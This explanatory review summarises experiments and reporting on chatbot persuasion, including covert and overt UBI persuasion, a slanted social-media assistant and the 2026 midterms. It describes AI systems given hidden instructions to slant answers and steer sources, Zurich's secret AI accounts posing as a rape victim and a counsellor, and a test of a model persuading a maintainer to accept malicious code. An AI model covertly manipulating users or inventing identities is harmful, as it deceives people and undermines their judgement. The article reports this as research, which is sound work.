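Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. They paid each participant $4 for every week in which the participant had at least ten conversations. In the final survey, participants rated three statements about guaranteed incomes, chatted briefly with another chatbot, and rated the statements again. This chatbot argued about UBI with the overt group and talked about autumn with everyone else.

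### Few openings

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about UBI. After five weeks, only a third had seen the subject come up. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about the economy to the home page for all three groups. By the end, UBI had come up at least once for 60 per cent of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

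The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. Arguments against UBI were harder to work in naturally than arguments for it, and the assistant often began them by conceding UBI's benefits. Over the eight weeks, the assistant argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person.

The covert and overt approaches had very different results, each measured against people whose chatbot did not try to persuade them:

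| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a 0-to-100 scale | about 1 point | about 12 points |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rated as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
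| Rated as biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0 to 0.069 SD. It counts as significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for a shift in the expected direction. The effect on support for the monthly payment could be from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

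### Why the covert effect was so small

Many people in the covert group never encountered an argument about UBI, which lowers the average. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided the average shift by the increase in exposure. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the whole shift must come from that half of the group:

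0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

(The paper reports 0.068, calculated from unrounded figures.) This is still less than a fifth of the overt effect, so the rarity of the arguments explains only a factor of two of the tenfold gap. The estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its interval, 0.136 SD, is far below the overt effect of 0.36 SD.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark persuades people much less than a sustained conversation full of information, which fits the evidence that chatbots persuade partly by making many claims. The models were able to persuade people in an earlier test with 1,000 people on Prolific, where a single conversation about UBI shifted opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

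Timing probably also matters, because the overt group gave their opinions minutes after the conversation, while some of the covert group had last encountered an argument weeks before. In the British trials of persuasive chatbots, roughly 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the overt conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, which is twice the estimated covert effect on those reached rather than five times. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

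There is weak evidence that the effect faded within the covert group. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening to mention UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, and for them the estimated effect of encountering an argument was 0.14 SD. But the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 11 per cent of the conversations with an opening, so most of these respondents had probably not read an argument recently. The researchers also did not plan this comparison in advance.

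More exposure did not seem to produce more persuasion. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often an opening for persuasion would arise. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. But this test was too weak to settle the matter, because if each conversation had the same effect, the two groups should have moved by roughly 0.05 and 0.02 SD, a difference far too small to detect with this many people.

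### A slanted assistant and a topic people were already discussing

A side test on the same platform more closely resembles asking a chatbot about a contested question. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was randomly given one of two hidden instructions. One was to argue that social media benefits mental health, avoid volunteering any harms, and steer web searches toward favourable sources. The other was to give the benefits and harms roughly equal weight.

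People with the favourable assistant ended up 0.168 SD more positive about social media than people with the balanced one. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later, and between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks after that. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers had removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant.

Much of the difference came from two statements about harm. People with the favourable assistant were less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people's mental health, or that scientists agree it is harmful. The gap on the second statement was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. One-sided text can apparently change what people believe experts think, which may affect how they judge the next article they read on the subject.

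The initial effect is about five times the covert effect on UBI, although the slant was hidden in both cases. It is also close to the effect of slanted writing assistants, which is about 0.2 SD. The tests that found the two larger effects gave people a reason to spend time on the topic, whereas a person who gets a sentence about UBI while planning a budget can easily ignore it.

The social media test also has weaknesses. The researchers did not register it in advance, and they compared the slanted assistant with a balanced one rather than with no assistant. The balanced assistant described harms as well as benefits, so part of the difference could come from its users becoming more critical of social media.

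### What users noticed

The covert group were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it. Both ratings were lower by 0.113 SD, or about 3.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, because it could drive users away.

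The only evidence for this downside is what people said. They trusted the assistant about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages, though payment gave them a reason to keep using it. Still, the instruction seems to have changed opinions of the assistant more than opinions of UBI, which would be a poor tradeoff for a company.

A more forceful approach would be easier to spot, as the ratings of the overt conversation show. It might also make the assistant less pleasant to use. The researchers generated new replies to opening messages from the covert group's conversations, this time under the overt instruction. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the overt ones.

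### How far the result extends

The experiment covered only one issue, which the researchers chose because opinions on it should be easy to change. They expect even smaller effects on polarized issues or in a high-profile election. A company could instead push users slightly left or right on many subjects at once, which this experiment did not test. Velez and colleagues point out that such a slant would give outsiders more chances to detect it.

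The instruction was also deliberately restrained. When a second model judged a closing paragraph about UBI to be forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it. A company willing to take more risks could raise its subject more often or argue at greater length.

The researchers also didn't train the models to be persuasive. Choosing replies with a reward model made chatbots more persuasive in the British trials, but those were long conversations about politics, and nobody knows whether the method would make a two-sentence aside more persuasive. The UBI instruction didn't direct the assistant to slanted sources either, though using them could make its claims look better supported.

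Being in a paid study could have affected the results in either direction. Payment probably led to more conversations, and so more chances to persuade, than ordinary use would. But participants had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, and such warnings can reduce a chatbot's influence. By the end, they had also answered a question about UBI roughly a dozen times, which may have made them more aware of their own position and less likely to change it.

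The participants were not typical voters. Fewer than one in 1,000 people invited enrolled, and about half of the 3,160 participants were registered Democrats, while 16 per cent were Republicans. They seem to have been harder to persuade than the paid volunteers on Prolific, since one overt conversation moved them by only 0.36 SD. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that results from survey websites can exaggerate how much even an overt conversation would persuade people elsewhere.

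### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italians each had four conversations with a chatbot, a week apart. Each person discussed the same topic in all four conversations, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek or Mistral models.

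After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100, a measure the researchers call conviction. They also rated how much the conversation had changed their views. Conviction hardly changed over the four weeks, and people who started with high conviction rarely became much less convinced. Ratings of opinion change varied more and tended to be higher among people who trusted language models more.

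These results fit the lack of build-up in the UBI experiment, but they are weak evidence that the conversations had no effect. People first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the study couldn't measure that conversation's effect. All 770 people talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell how their convictions would have changed without one. The software also offered users ready-made challenges, such as asking the chatbot whether it was sure, which may have made them more critical than usual.

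The paper's title also overstates what its data show. People who trust AI may be easier to persuade, or they may be more willing to say that an AI influenced them. Someone who reports a large change of opinion but rates their original arguments as highly as before may have enjoyed the conversation without learning much from it.

### How often people ask chatbots about politics

Opportunities for political persuasion are also rare outside experiments. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

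The figures from Velez's platform are similar. About 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms, while immigration came up in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. At a rate of 0.51 per cent, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, uses a narrower category and data from April and May. Politics and public records made up about half a per cent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 per cent ended in advice or a recommendation.

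People ask more about politics when they vote. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the political share of conversations rose by about 20 per cent relative to 22 states that voted later. The rise in November was much larger. On Election Day, about 10 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is roughly ten times the share in late September.

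A small share of conversations can still involve many people. In the British survey, 13 per cent of eligible voters had recently asked a chatbot about politics. The figures from Claude may not apply to other chatbots, because many people use Claude for work or study.

Anthropic found that most users overall wanted information, such as where a candidate stood, but that they asked for help with a decision much more often for judicial races and ballot measures. Most voters know little about these contests, and persuasive chatbots have had some of their largest effects on unfamiliar subjects, such as the psychedelics measure in Massachusetts.

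### Chatbots and campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson knew it tended to agree with him and called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studied the same tendency in the number game, told NPR that such users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

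A chatbot's answer might also be slanted without any hidden instruction, because even a careful answer can give more space to the candidate who has published more. When Johnson asked ChatGPT about immigration, it described the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, in some detail. It said it had found less material from the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and had avoided guessing.

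Campaigns have noticed this. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that supports liberal candidates, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots tell voters about them. Haines leads a team that built a system to influence those answers, so he has an interest in making this claim. But if he is right, a campaign could influence a chatbot's answers without help from the company that runs it.

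CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports on other campaigns that used chatbots to text voters, record their concerns and sometimes try to change their minds. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", used one as a candidate.

Getting voters to answer is harder than sending the messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. At those rates, about 1,700 of 100,000 voters would reply, and 170 to 340 would talk for that long. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, about one in ten people said they would change their vote. Even if the same share of those who replied did change theirs, the campaign would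 gain about 170 votes.

### Has laboratory persuasion reached the outside world?

Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI messages did not change many minds late in the midterm campaign. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending and lost badly. If the messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

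Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. His explanation is that experiments test persuasion in "easy-mode", because participants agree to pay attention and treat the chatbot as trustworthy.

Simon makes a similar argument about attention, and adds that people's views are hard to shift once they have formed. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That would be a useful saving for a campaign, but not a dramatic one. In another article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is more likely to damage democracy by slowly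 eroding trust in institutions than by swinging elections.

The evidence about attention is strong, and the UBI experiment supports it. The election results are much weaker evidence. An advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement, so we can learn little about chatbots from its failure. A four-point polling error can have many causes and could easily hide a one-point shift in either direction. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches.

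Laboratory experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that real manipulators would ignore. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o based on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum, the accounts did better than about 98 per cent of users at changing people's minds. The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

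The Zurich experiment shows that AI persuasion can work on people who aren't paid to listen. But the forum exists for people who want their views challenged, so getting their attention is almost as easy as in a survey. The two percentiles also come from different kinds of judgement, so the gap between them may not mean much. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general.

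The effects are limited today but could grow. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI may soon surpass the best human manipulators. Manipulation can also do harm by changing one person's decision. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

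The best reply to Simon and Tadepalli on public opinion is that getting attention is a problem mainly for persuaders who have to find an audience. Someone who asks an assistant about a ballot measure has chosen the subject, probably has no settled view, and wants to read the answer. The social media test suggests that a hidden slant in that answer could have a modest effect that lasts for weeks. There is no evidence that a company slanted its assistant's answers in the midterms, but the failure of campaign texts and advertisements doesn't show that slanted answers would fail.

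Velez and colleagues note that a slanted answer leaves evidence, because the slant has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could regularly ask the chatbot the same questions and look for changes. They would have to ask each question many times, in many wordings, because even trivial changes to a question altered the sources behind Google's summaries, and because an assistant that remembers its users might give an auditor and a voter different answers.
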